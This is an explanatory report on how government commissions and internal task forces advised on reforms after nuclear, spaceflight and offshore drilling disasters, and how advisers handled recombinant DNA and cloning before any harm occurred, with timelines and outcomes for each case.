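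The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ten-year review, *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission*, lists many changes in training, inspection, control rooms and emergency drills. The agency's leadership structure changed less. Carter's plan to strengthen the chairman took effect in 1980. He set up the outside oversight committee that March, but it was abolished after issuing a report on reactor licensing in July 1981. The Senate passed a bill in 1988 to put a single administrator in charge, but the House never acted on it. A decade after the accident, the agency was still waiting for a second building to bring its headquarters staff together in one place, as the President's Commission had advised.

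Outside auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) found a similar pattern of quick progress followed by delay. In *Problems and Delays Overshadow NRC's Initial Success in Improving Reactor Operators' Capabilities* (1982), the GAO concluded that operator training had improved within two years of the accident but that the NRC's efforts then lost momentum. In *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Should Report on Progress in Implementing Lessons Learned* (1985), it found that utilities had completed 84 percent of the tasks in the NRC's post-accident plan at the 51 plants it had information on.

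Much of this would have happened without the Kemeny commission. An NRC task force had already published urgent recommendations that summer, and the agency began rewriting its emergency planning rules in July. A separate $3 million inquiry, which the NRC commissioned from the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached most of the same conclusions in January 1980. The commission's clearest effect was on the NRC's leadership, which Carter changed in direct response to its advice.

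The industry's most important reform began independently of the Kemeny commission's final report. *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives* (Mattson, 1979) states that four trade groups announced plans for a safety institute on June 28, 1979, four months before that report. Utility executives had realized that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations opened in January 1980. It inspects and rates plants, and it relies on embarrassing poor performers in front of their peers. When the NRC discovered in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania regularly slept on duty, the institute pressed the owner's board to replace the company's top executives. Walker reports that safety indicators improved across the industry after the mid-1980s.

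Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to the institute, but startups with new reactor designs have been slower to join. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program had joined the institute's supplier program. Companies that have never run a reactor have less reason to feel that they share the fate of those that have.

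In a 1980 article, excerpted in MIT Technology Review's *Notes on a Meltdown* (2009), Kemeny predicted that the industry would put itself out of business if it ignored advice like his. The industry took most of the advice, but utilities still ordered no new reactors for three decades. The accident hurt nuclear power, but so did cost overruns, high interest rates and weak demand for electricity, which a safety commission could not fix.

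### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Six days later President Reagan created a commission to find the probable cause and recommend corrective action. It had 120 days from the date of his order, so time spent hiring staff left less time to investigate.

William Rogers, a former secretary of state, led the 13-member Challenger commission, which included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride, the test pilot Chuck Yeager, the physicist Richard Feynman and several aerospace engineers. They knew far more about their subject than Kemeny's commission had, but they were also closer to the agency under investigation, NASA, where Ride still worked. Reagan's order gave them no subpoena power, but they needed it less than Kemeny's commission had, because most of the evidence belonged to NASA, which answered to the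 president.

The members first expected to rely heavily on NASA's own investigation. They changed their minds after a closed session on February 10, when Allan McDonald, a manager at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, spoke up to say that the company's engineers had advised against the launch. Five days later Rogers announced that the decision process might have been flawed and asked NASA to keep everyone who had taken part in the decision out of the investigation.

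The physical cause was the failure of a joint in the right-hand booster. Rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold and let hot gas escape. Feynman demonstrated the stiffening at a televised hearing by dropping a piece of the rubber into ice water. Challenger launched at 36 degrees Fahrenheit. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers had recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53 degrees, the lowest for any earlier flight. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama objected, and Thiokol's executives overruled their engineers. The officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

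Rogers reported on June 6, about four months after Reagan's order. His commission identified the launch decision as a contributing cause of the accident. It also found that NASA and Thiokol had known about damage to the seals for years and had come to accept it, while managers tried to meet a flight schedule that the agency lacked the people and spare parts to keep.

In October, a House committee that had investigated the same accident said the commission had put too much weight on poor communication. The committee thought the fundamental problem was years of bad technical judgment by people who had the relevant facts. The difference matters for reform because a new reporting line helps only if the person who receives the warning understands it.

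The Challenger commission made nine recommendations. Reagan told NASA to carry them out, and on July 14, 1986, the agency sent him a plan that accepted them all. Engineers redesigned the booster joint while an independent panel from the National Research Council reviewed their work. NASA created a safety office whose head reported to the agency's administrator, brought astronauts into management, and moved control of the shuttle program from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington. Shuttles flew again in September 1988.

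Some of this had started before the accident. Thiokol had a team working on the seals in 1985, and NASA had already ordered new steel casings with a better joint. The Air Force, which did not want to depend on the shuttle, had ordered new disposable rockets that year. The commission itself made public how the launch decision was made. NASA's internal investigation would surely have found the leaking joint, but it is much less certain that the agency would have published an account of its managers overriding a warning.

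### Columbia

After the Challenger accident, NASA flew 87 shuttle missions without losing another crew. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch 16 days earlier and made a hole in the left wing.

After Challenger, NASA wrote a contingency plan that specified in advance which officials would serve on an investigation board, so it could activate one the same day Columbia was lost in 2003. Harold Gehman, a retired admiral, led the board. Members of Congress complained that it could not be independent because NASA had chartered it, and the agency revised the charter and added outside members, bringing the total to 13.

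The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published five recommendations between April and July 2003, before its final report. In the first two, on April 17, the board asked NASA to thoroughly inspect the carbon panels on the wings of its remaining shuttles and to have government satellites photograph every shuttle in orbit. Later ones dealt with repairs in space and better launch cameras. NASA could start on all of them under its existing authority, and none depended on a finished account of the accident.

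The Columbia board's final report came out on August 26, 2003, with 29 recommendations, 15 of which NASA was to complete before the next flight. It compared the accident at length with Challenger. Managers had grown used to leaking seals before Challenger, and had come to regard foam strikes as a maintenance problem before Columbia. Engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing while it was in orbit could not get their managers to ask for them. Schedule pressure had also returned, this time from the construction of the International Space Station. The board concluded that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam".

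The board also examined what had become of the Rogers reforms. The redesigned joint had held on every flight, but the organizational changes had eroded. The head of the safety office had no direct authority over safety staff in the shuttle program, whose funding came from the managers they were supposed to check. In 1996 NASA had moved control of the program back to Houston, reversing a change it had made after Challenger. The shuttle's budget had also lost roughly 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade.

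That does not prove that the Rogers Commission failed. Seventeen years is a long time for a reform to survive new administrators and budget cuts, and nobody had the job of checking whether this one was surviving. Rogers had asked NASA for a progress report after one year, but his commission had dissolved by then. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reviewed the whole record only because seven more people had died in 2003.

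The Columbia board's advice had mixed results. NASA created an engineering and safety center outside the shuttle program and gave independent engineers more say over technical requirements. A task group monitoring the return to flight concluded in 2005 that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 conditions, including the one on stopping debris from the tank. NASA launched Discovery that July anyway, and a large piece of foam came off. It missed the shuttle, but NASA waited another year before the next flight. The shuttles made 22 flights after Columbia without another fatal accident, and NASA retired them in 2011.

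### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas rushed up from a well that BP was finishing in the Gulf of Mexico and ignited on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. On May 21, while the oil was still flowing, President Obama signed an order creating a commission to examine the root causes and propose ways to prevent and respond to future spills. It had six months from its first meeting, in July, to do this.

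Bob Graham, a former Democratic senator from Florida, and William Reilly, who had run the Environmental Protection Agency under a Republican president, co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission. The other five members included a marine scientist, a physicist and the head of an environmental group. None was a petroleum engineer, and supporters of drilling accused the panel of bias.

The House voted 420 to 1 in June to give the commission subpoena power, but Senate Republicans blocked the bill. Congress had given Kemeny the same power within six weeks. Graham and Reilly's staff had to rely on what the companies agreed to share and on evidence from other federal investigators. Halliburton, which had supplied the cement meant to seal the well, gave them samples of the ingredients, and Chevron tested the mixture in its own laboratory. None of Chevron's nine tests produced a stable cement. Relying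 on voluntary help works only when a company is willing or a competitor has the right equipment, and it is a poor way to find an internal memorandum like Dunn's.

The Deepwater Horizon commission published its report on January 11, 2011. It found that BP, Halliburton and Transocean, the rig's owner, had made a series of mistakes, including misreading a pressure test that showed the well was not sealed. Many of their decisions had saved time and money while adding risk. The commission traced the blowout to systemic failures in the industry and the government, rather than to one reckless company, and warned that without significant reform such a disaster "might well recur". The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, also collected billions of dollars in revenue from it, and its inspectors lacked the training and resources to keep up as companies moved into deeper water.

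By then the government had already made several changes. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had announced the breakup of the Minerals Management Service on May 19, two days before Obama created the commission, and he later separated safety enforcement from leasing and revenue collection. His department had also halted deepwater drilling for several months. In October 2010 it issued a rule, first proposed in 2009, requiring offshore operators to run formal safety management programs. The commission endorsed this direction and wanted to go further, with a safety agency protected from political interference and funded by industry fees.

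The commissioners also wanted oil companies to set up a safety institute modeled on the one that nuclear utilities had created in 1979. They warned against placing it within the American Petroleum Institute because that organization was the industry's main lobbyist. In 2011, the industry created the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

Congress passed no major drilling safety law in response to the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, and it kept the $75 million limit on an operator's liability for economic damage from a spill, which the commission considered far too low. Congress's one substantial response was a 2012 law that sent 80 percent of the spill's water pollution penalties to restoration in the Gulf region. The commission had recommended that figure, but Gulf state legislators had their own reasons to want the money.

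Unlike the members of the Kemeny and Rogers commissions, the former Deepwater Horizon commissioners stayed together as a private group, Oil Spill Commission Action, and published report cards on what had happened to their recommendations. They gave Congress a D in April 2012 and a D+ a year later, after it passed the restoration law. The administration and the industry received higher grades. Newspapers reported these simple verdicts each spring, but Congress did not pass the safety laws the commissioners asked for.

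Reforms made by regulation remained easy to change. The Interior Department issued a detailed rule on well control in 2016, six years after the blowout. The Trump administration relaxed it in 2019, and the Biden administration restored parts of it in 2023.

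## How have experts delivered usable advice within three months?

Two task forces inside the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a German commission on nuclear power and a team at the US Interior Department took four to fifteen weeks to report, and governments acted on at least part of their advice within a year. The commissions on Three Mile Island, Challenger and Deepwater Horizon took four to eight months.

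| Group | Time to report | Who wrote the advice | First binding action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons Learned Task Force, 1979 | About two months | 22 NRC employees | NRC requirements, with the first deadline in January 1980 |
| Near-Term Task Force, 2011 | Fifteen weeks | Six NRC employees | Three orders, eight months after the report |
| German Ethics Commission, 2011 | Eight weeks | 17 academics, politicians, church leaders and others | A law that parliament passed a month after the report |
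| Interior Department safety report, 2010 | Four weeks | Department staff, with outside reviewers | A drilling moratorium, within days |

### The Lessons Learned Task Force, 1979

In May 1979, while President Carter's commission on Three Mile Island was still getting started, the NRC's reactor licensing office formed a team of the agency's own engineers and scientists. Roger Mattson of the Division of Systems Safety led the 22 members, who included specialists in reactor systems, operator licensing, inspection and research, and one person from the legal office. They published the *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (1979) in July, about two months after they began.

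They decided early what to leave out. The members voted on proposals one at a time and kept a measure only if two thirds of those present supported it. A short-term measure had to add substantial protection for the public, be specific enough for utilities to start on promptly, and be "not likely to be overturned or contradicted" by the investigations still under way. This let the members finish before anyone had a full account of the accident. They could see, for example, that a control room should show whether a valve is really closed, even without knowing exactly why the operators had misunderstood their instruments.

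The members produced 23 requirements in 12 areas. Besides the valve indicators, they wanted emergency pumps that started automatically and better procedures for small leaks. Each shift was to include an adviser with a science or engineering degree who had trained in how accidents develop. Plants also had to keep unneeded people out of the control room in an emergency and give the engineers a separate room to work in. Fewer than a third of the members supported one measure, which they had printed as a minority recommendation.

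When a problem was clearly serious but the members could not yet specify a remedy, they asked utilities to commit to doing the studies or tests by a set date. For example, every type of relief and safety valve had to go through full-scale testing by July 1981.

The deadlines reflected what utilities could physically do. They had until January 1, 1980 to change procedures and until January 1, 1981 to design, buy and install equipment. Some requirements spanned both phases. For example, plants first had to teach operators to recognize an overheating core with the instruments they had, and then install better ones.

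The task force also avoided most of the legal delay. Twenty of its requirements fit within the NRC's existing regulations, so the agency could impose them without writing new rules. For the other three, the task force asked for rules that would take effect immediately.

On August 1 several hundred utility representatives came to Bethesda, Maryland, to question Mattson and the leaders of three other NRC groups, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NRC Staff Meeting to Discuss the Status of TMI-2 Task Groups* (1979). The NRC then turned the recommendations into requirements by letter, warning utilities that more might follow when the outside investigations finished. Utilities were already carrying out the short-term measures when the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* appeared in October.

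That final report dealt with the questions the members had postponed, including whether designers should have to plan for a melting core, which the rules had treated as too unlikely to consider. The members had hoped to finish by about September 1 but needed until October, and they stated many of their proposals as general goals.

The July recommendation that went furthest beyond equipment and procedures met resistance. It called for a plant to shut down within hours if human error had completely disabled a safety function, as closed valves had done at Three Mile Island. A senior executive would have to explain the failure at a public meeting before the NRC allowed a restart. The members estimated that about 1 percent of some 3,000 incident reports in 1978 involved such a loss. At that rate, the rule would have shut down a plant about every 12 days.

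The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's standing board of expert advisers, wasn't convinced. Its chairman, Max Carbon, wrote in August that measures short of shutdown might work equally well (Carbon, 1979). The members had considered fines but thought they would take too long to send a clear signal.

The NRC made many fixes without an overall policy. NSAC, the utilities' safety analysis center, said the agency's later action plan needed a clear national safety policy to connect its narrow technical requirements. The center's members had an interest in fewer requirements, but an NRC team made a related criticism 32 years later. It found that the agency had not put some of its post-accident measures through a structured review, and had later removed them because they did little for safety. Those measures came from several investigations, so the task force was only partly to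 blame.

### The Near-Term Task Force after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami roughly eight meters higher than the plant could withstand disabled most of its emergency generators. Three reactors lost cooling, which damaged their fuel.

The NRC's chairman ordered a review 12 days later, and on March 30 the agency's senior manager signed a charter. It named the members, listed the technical issues they had to cover and scheduled briefings for the commissioners at about 30, 60 and 90 days. The six members had more than 135 years of combined regulatory experience. One, Gary Holahan, had served on the 1979 task force.

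Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011) delivered *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* on July 12, 104 days after the charter and two weeks later than planned. They could draw on the whole Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Staff in Washington and the regional offices briefed them, and colleagues the NRC had sent to Japan passed on what they learned. When the task force wanted to know whether American plants kept their severe-accident guidelines up to date, NRC inspectors went and checked. A commission of outsiders would have had to negotiate for much of this help.

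Information from Japan was still poor. The damaged reactors had not reached a stable shutdown, and the team relied on what the Japanese government and the plant's owner had published. So the members concentrated on what would happen if a disaster cut off all power to an American plant for days, a question that didn't depend on the exact sequence of events at Fukushima. Mindful of 1979, they also rejected general improvements that had no connection to the accident.

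They concluded that American plants could safely keep running, and made 12 broad recommendations. These included checking each plant's earthquake and flood defenses against current knowledge, preparing for long power failures, and improving the vents that release pressure from certain reactors. An appendix grouped the recommended actions by the legal tool each needed. The members wanted 12 orders, which the NRC could issue fairly quickly, and seven new rules, which typically take several years. Some of the orders would protect plants until the rules were ready. Other items were tasks for the NRC's staff or subjects for longer study.

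The commissioners had the staff rank the task force's recommendations by urgency, which the task force had not done. NucNet's *US Regulators Seeking Action on Japan Task Force Recommendations* lists the deadlines: September 9 for a paper on what to start without delay, October 3 for the rest, and 18 months for the first recommendation, a broad reform of how the NRC regulates. Borchardt (2011) explained in *Prioritization of Recommended Actions to Be Taken in Response to Fukushima Lessons* that the staff put items in the top tier if they were important for safety and the agency had the people to begin. Items in the middle tier had to wait for technical work, scarce specialists or the completion of something else, and those in the bottom tier mainly needed more study.

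Staffing therefore mattered almost as much as danger in setting priorities. The NRC's *Staff Assessment and Prioritization of Near-Term Task Force (NTTF) Recommendations* warned of a shortage of seismologists and hydrologists, both in the agency and in the industry. The earthquake and flood reviews alone would take NRC staff about 50 person-years. The agency's budget request for the coming year predated the accident and included no money for this work.

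One commissioner wrote that a clearer, shared understanding of how the accident had unfolded was key to learning from it. The industry expected to produce an agreed timeline in November, which the commissioner said would help as the work went on (NRC voting record). The Commission approved the staff's ranking and went ahead with the first two tiers.

The NRC issued three orders on March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the Fukushima accident. Utilities had to be able to keep fuel cool through a long loss of power, install reliable vents at reactors similar to Fukushima's, and fit gauges that showed the water level in their used-fuel pools. For the first requirement, the industry had proposed a plan called FLEX in December 2011, which relied on portable equipment. The NRC (2012) set the result that plants had to achieve and left them more choice about how to achieve it than its task force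 had recommended.

The orders also needed exceptions to the usual legal rule that the NRC must show a new requirement for existing plants is worth its cost. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders*, the commissioners declared two of the orders necessary for adequate protection of the public, which exempted them from that rule. They granted the order on pool gauges a special exemption.

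Utilities had to comply within two refuelings or by the end of 2016, whichever came first, but many received more time. According to the NRC's *Post Fukushima Order Implementation Status* (2021), every plant had met the requirements for gauges by June 2017, for emergency cooling by June 2018 and for vents by June 2019. The agency had expanded the vent requirements in 2013.

The slower recommendations lost much of their force. In December 2016 the NRC's staff proposed a rule that would have required plants to protect against the earthquake and flood risks they had just recalculated. The commissioners removed that provision in January 2019 by three votes to two. In *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019), the Union of Concerned Scientists accused them of leaving plants to rely on decades-old estimates. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response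 to Fukushima Accident* (2019), the majority replied that the NRC could still act plant by plant through the information requests it had already sent. The agency did keep this power, but using it requires a separate decision for each plant, which a general rule would not have. The rule the NRC published that August mainly made permanent what utilities had already done under the orders.

The broad reform was less successful. Miller and his colleagues had called the NRC's requirements a patchwork built up over decades. In January 2014 the NRC staff told the commissioners that the existing system was robust and that staff members had struggled to agree with one another. The commissioners closed the recommendation that May without adopting the new framework.

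An American Nuclear Society trade magazine judged that the task force's report might be the most influential document in the NRC's history, apart from laws and regulations. That seems fair for the report's effect on equipment, but the commissioners declined to follow its advice on the two questions where it would have changed how the NRC regulates.

### Germany's Ethics Commission

In autumn 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government passed a law letting Germany's reactors run for an average of 12 more years. On March 14, 2011, three days after the tsunami in Japan, she announced that she would suspend the extension for three months. The next day, she and the leaders of the states with nuclear plants agreed to take the seven oldest reactors offline. On March 22, she announced an Ethics Commission on a Safe Energy Supply, which worked from April 4 to May 28.

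Klaus Töpfer, a former German environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, the president of the country's main research funding body, led the 17-member commission. The other members included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck, a philosopher, the chief executive of the chemical company BASF and the head of the miners' and chemical workers' union. None came from the companies that ran Germany's nuclear reactors.

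The government could leave nuclear engineers off the Ethics Commission because it had asked the Reactor Safety Commission, a standing board, to review the engineering of all the plants at the same time. That board reported in mid-May that the plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and loss of power, though some of the older ones were poorly protected against aircraft crashes. This left the Ethics Commission to consider how much risk Germans should accept when they had other ways to make electricity, a question engineers can't settle. It held an all-day televised hearing in late April and did most of its other work in private.

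The members of Germany's commission on nuclear power disagreed about the ethics. Some thought the potential scale of a nuclear catastrophe ruled out nuclear power, however unlikely a catastrophe was. Others wanted to weigh nuclear risks against those of coal, gas and renewable energy. Both groups could accept that Germany had less dangerous alternatives, so they agreed on leaving nuclear power without agreeing on why. They recommended that Germany phase it out within a decade and never restart the seven oldest reactors or an eighth that was already out of service.

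The cabinet approved a bill on June 6, a week after receiving the report. On June 30 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed it by 513 votes to 79. Eight reactors closed permanently, and the other nine were to close in stages by the end of 2022.

Critics said the commission gave respectable cover to a policy change that Merkel had already made for political reasons. She had shut the oldest reactors before the commission existed, and two important state elections were due in late March. According to leaked minutes of a meeting with industrialists, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, linked the shutdown to those elections, although he denied saying so.

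Much of that is probably true, but a temporary shutdown did not commit the government to a date, a list of reactors or a law, and Merkel's own party had spent years defending nuclear power. The commission gave the party's legislators a reason to change their position, and the opposition Social Democrats and Greens could vote for a policy close to the phase-out they had passed in 2002. The case is better evidence that a commission can quickly build broad agreement on a decision than that it can quickly make the decision itself.

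The government accepted the exit date but not all of the advice. The commission had wanted an independent commissioner in parliament and a national forum to monitor the change. Instead, the ministries wrote progress reports, and a panel of four academics commented on them.

Acting quickly also led to defeats in court. Judges ruled in 2013 that Hesse's March 2011 order closing the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the state had not given the plant's owner, RWE, a proper hearing. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out but found that the plant owners deserved compensation for some of their losses. The government agreed in 2021 to pay them about €2.4 billion. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the phase-out cost society billions of euros a year, mostly through deaths from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much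 of the lost nuclear power. The commission had discussed coal, but eight weeks gave it little time to compare the two risks. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### The 30-day report on offshore drilling

On April 30, 2010, ten days after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, President Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to report on what further precautions offshore drilling needed. Salazar delivered the report on May 27, while the well was still leaking and six weeks before the president's commission on the spill first met.

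His department regulated offshore drilling, so its staff knew the equipment and the rules. They consulted engineers from universities and industry, and seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering reviewed their draft recommendations. Most of the recommendations were technical. Drilling companies would have to get independent engineers to check their blowout preventers, the stacks of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency. They would also have to follow stricter rules on cement and well design.

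Salazar's summary at the front of the report went further, calling for a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling that would stop work on 33 wells. Eight of the outside experts protested that this misrepresented them. The draft they had seen proposed halting permits for new deepwater wells and pausing work at the 33 existing ones only long enough to test their safety equipment. They thought a blanket moratorium would do little to reduce risk and might hurt the economy more than the spill.

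The department's inspector general investigated and reported in November 2010 that White House staff had edited the summary late in the night before publication, moving the sentence about the expert review to directly after the moratorium. Readers would naturally conclude that the experts had reviewed the moratorium too. Officials told the investigators that they had never meant to suggest this, and blamed rushed editing. The inspector general found that the wording could have been clearer but that the department had not definitively broken the law on the quality of government information. It noted that the department had apologized to the experts and publicly corrected the impression.

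On June 22, Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, blocked the moratorium after companies that served the drilling industry sued. He cited the experts' complaint and found that the department had not justified such a broad halt. Salazar issued a new moratorium with a longer explanation on July 12 and lifted it in October.

The technical recommendations lasted longer. The department turned many of them into an emergency rule on October 14. Five days later Feldman ruled that the department should not have imposed some of them in June without public comment, but the new rule was already in place. A moratorium may have been a reasonable choice while nobody knew why the well had failed. The law allowed Salazar to use his own judgment, and he could have defended the moratorium on that basis, but his department made the mistake of letting it look like the experts' judgment.

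### What made them fast, and what insiders miss

None of these groups spent its first months looking for staff. The NRC and the Interior Department assigned their own employees. Germany's Ethics Commission was new, but it borrowed the head of its secretariat from the country's Council for Sustainable Development and left the engineering to the Reactor Safety Commission. A government that wants quick advice on a technology nobody regulates has fewer such people to call on and would have to find them before the emergency.

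The questions were also narrow. The two NRC teams asked which changes existing plants needed, and Salazar's staff asked the same about drilling. Merkel's commission had a broader subject, but its choice was mostly about when to close the reactors. Each group also reported to someone who could act on its answer. The NRC could bind utilities by order, Salazar could suspend drilling, and Merkel had a majority in parliament. The Fukushima recommendations slowed where they needed a new rule or a new majority among the commissioners.

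Insiders work faster but overlook problems, especially in their own organization. All 23 of the 1979 requirements applied to utilities. The task force promised to review the licensing office's role in an accident, but said some of that work should wait until others had examined the agency's performance. Kemeny's commission, which reported three months later, found that the NRC itself was a large part of the problem.

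The 2011 team was more willing to criticize the NRC's rules, but it still left out issues that others thought obvious. In October 2011, Borchardt listed six further issues with a clear connection to Fukushima, drawn from suggestions by NRC staff, Congress, other governments and the public. The issues included filters on the vents, the size of the zones that plants prepare to evacuate, and moving used fuel out of crowded pools into dry casks. Miller's team acknowledged that its deadline had limited its contact with outsiders.

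They also said little about how a regulator can become too close to the industry it oversees. The Japanese parliament's commission on Fukushima, which had subpoena power and no serving officials as members, did not report until July 2012. It found that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner had made the disaster possible.

Outsiders miss things too, as the German lawsuits showed, so a government may need advice from both insiders and outsiders. The 1979 task force planned for this by postponing some of the most basic decisions until Carter's commission and the NRC's special inquiry had finished. By the time Kemeny described what was wrong with the NRC, utilities were already rewriting their emergency procedures.

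## Can a commission deal with a new technology before it does harm?

Experts have advised the US government on new biological techniques since the 1970s, usually before a technique had done any known harm. These biologists and ethicists had to judge experiments that nobody had done yet, whereas the Kemeny and Rogers commissions investigated accidents that had already happened. When no harm followed, the biologists and ethicists couldn't tell whether their precautions had prevented a disaster or there had been little danger. Outsiders can still check whether the advice was clear, whether it came in time and whether anyone followed it.

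### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join a piece of DNA from one organism to DNA from another. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it while multiplying. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned an experiment that could have put DNA from a monkey virus into this bacterium. The virus caused tumors in rodents. Berg postponed the work in 1971 after other biologists objected. In 1973 scientists at a research conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

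Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumors, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked researchers only to think carefully before doing the same with other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

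The 11 signers admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile research. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method the year before, so the signers were giving up some of their own most promising work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists had tried nothing like it since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany could use.

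Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". It was easy to keep because few laboratories had the technique, their leaders knew each other, and the pause covered only some of the work. Berg's committee had also arranged a meeting that could end it, whereas Kemeny's commissioners never agreed on how a halt to reactor construction should end.

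About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organizers reported that most of the work should go ahead if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and they sorted experiments by that risk.

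| Containment | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Copying DNA from frogs or insects |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters, low air pressure in the laboratory, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from mammals or birds |
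| High | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria | Making a highly virulent human pathogen resistant to antibiotics |
| Nothing adequate yet | Postpone the work | Copying genes for toxins, or DNA from very dangerous microbes |

Sorting the experiments let the participants set rules without deciding whether recombinant DNA was safe, which they could not do. They compared experiments with each other and were strictest where they knew least. They expected to correct their first guesses, so they set the standards high and planned to loosen them as evidence came in. Their most useful technical idea was to breed bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Unlike an airlock, this safeguard did not depend on a technician remembering to close a door. They thought it could make the work safer by "many orders of magnitude".

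The NIH had set up the advisory committee in October 1974, and it first met the day after the Asilomar conference ended. The members spent more than a year turning the conference's summary statement into detailed rules. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director, issued the guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after Berg's letter. The guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement in several ways and banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

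Congress had passed no law on the subject, but the NIH could enforce the guidelines without one. It made them what NIH (2026) still calls a "term and condition of award", so a university that broke them could lose its grants. That covered most of the laboratories doing the work. The voluntary pause had given scientists time, the sorting had let most experiments restart, and the grant conditions kept researchers following the sorting after the early alarm had worn off. The conditions didn't cover companies that took no federal money, though several promised to follow the guidelines anyway. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to bind the rest, but many scientists lobbied against them and none became law.

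The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, after experiments suggested that laboratory strains of *E. coli* were unlikely to spread disease. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria. The epidemics that Berg's committee had feared never happened, and James Watson, who had signed the letter, later regretted it. Critics of the letter can fairly say that the danger was small all along, though nobody knew that in 1974 and most researchers lost only months.

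Other critics objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists had been making public policy in private. The people who wanted to do the experiments had decided when the pause would begin and end. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar*, a generally favorable look back after 25 years, describes the participants as "an elite group". The organizers also left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and the summary statement mentions industry, medicine and agriculture mainly as places where serious problems might arise later.

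Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested the complaint that scientists had excluded the public. In July 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderate-risk work, the city council halted such experiments and appointed a board of residents to study them. None of the members was a molecular biologist. After about six months, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additional safeguards. This was close to the scientists' own answer, which suggests that Berg and his colleagues could have included the public with little downside. Their narrow agenda did more lasting damage than the exclusion. When genetically modified crops reached the market in the 1990s, people argued about corporate control, the environment and whom to trust, and Asilomar offered little help with these disputes.

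The guidelines are still in force. In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would also cover ordinary disease-causing microbes and toxins. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would reduce paperwork for low-risk research. Compliance would remain a condition of funding.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned by replacing the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell. On February 24 President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, which he had created in 1995, to report within 90 days on the legal and ethical questions. Its chairman was Harold Shapiro, the president of Princeton University. Within days Clinton also barred federal money for human cloning attempts and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily. Unlike the pause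 that Berg's colleagues had placed on their own research, this halt came from the president and covered work that hardly any American scientist wanted to do.

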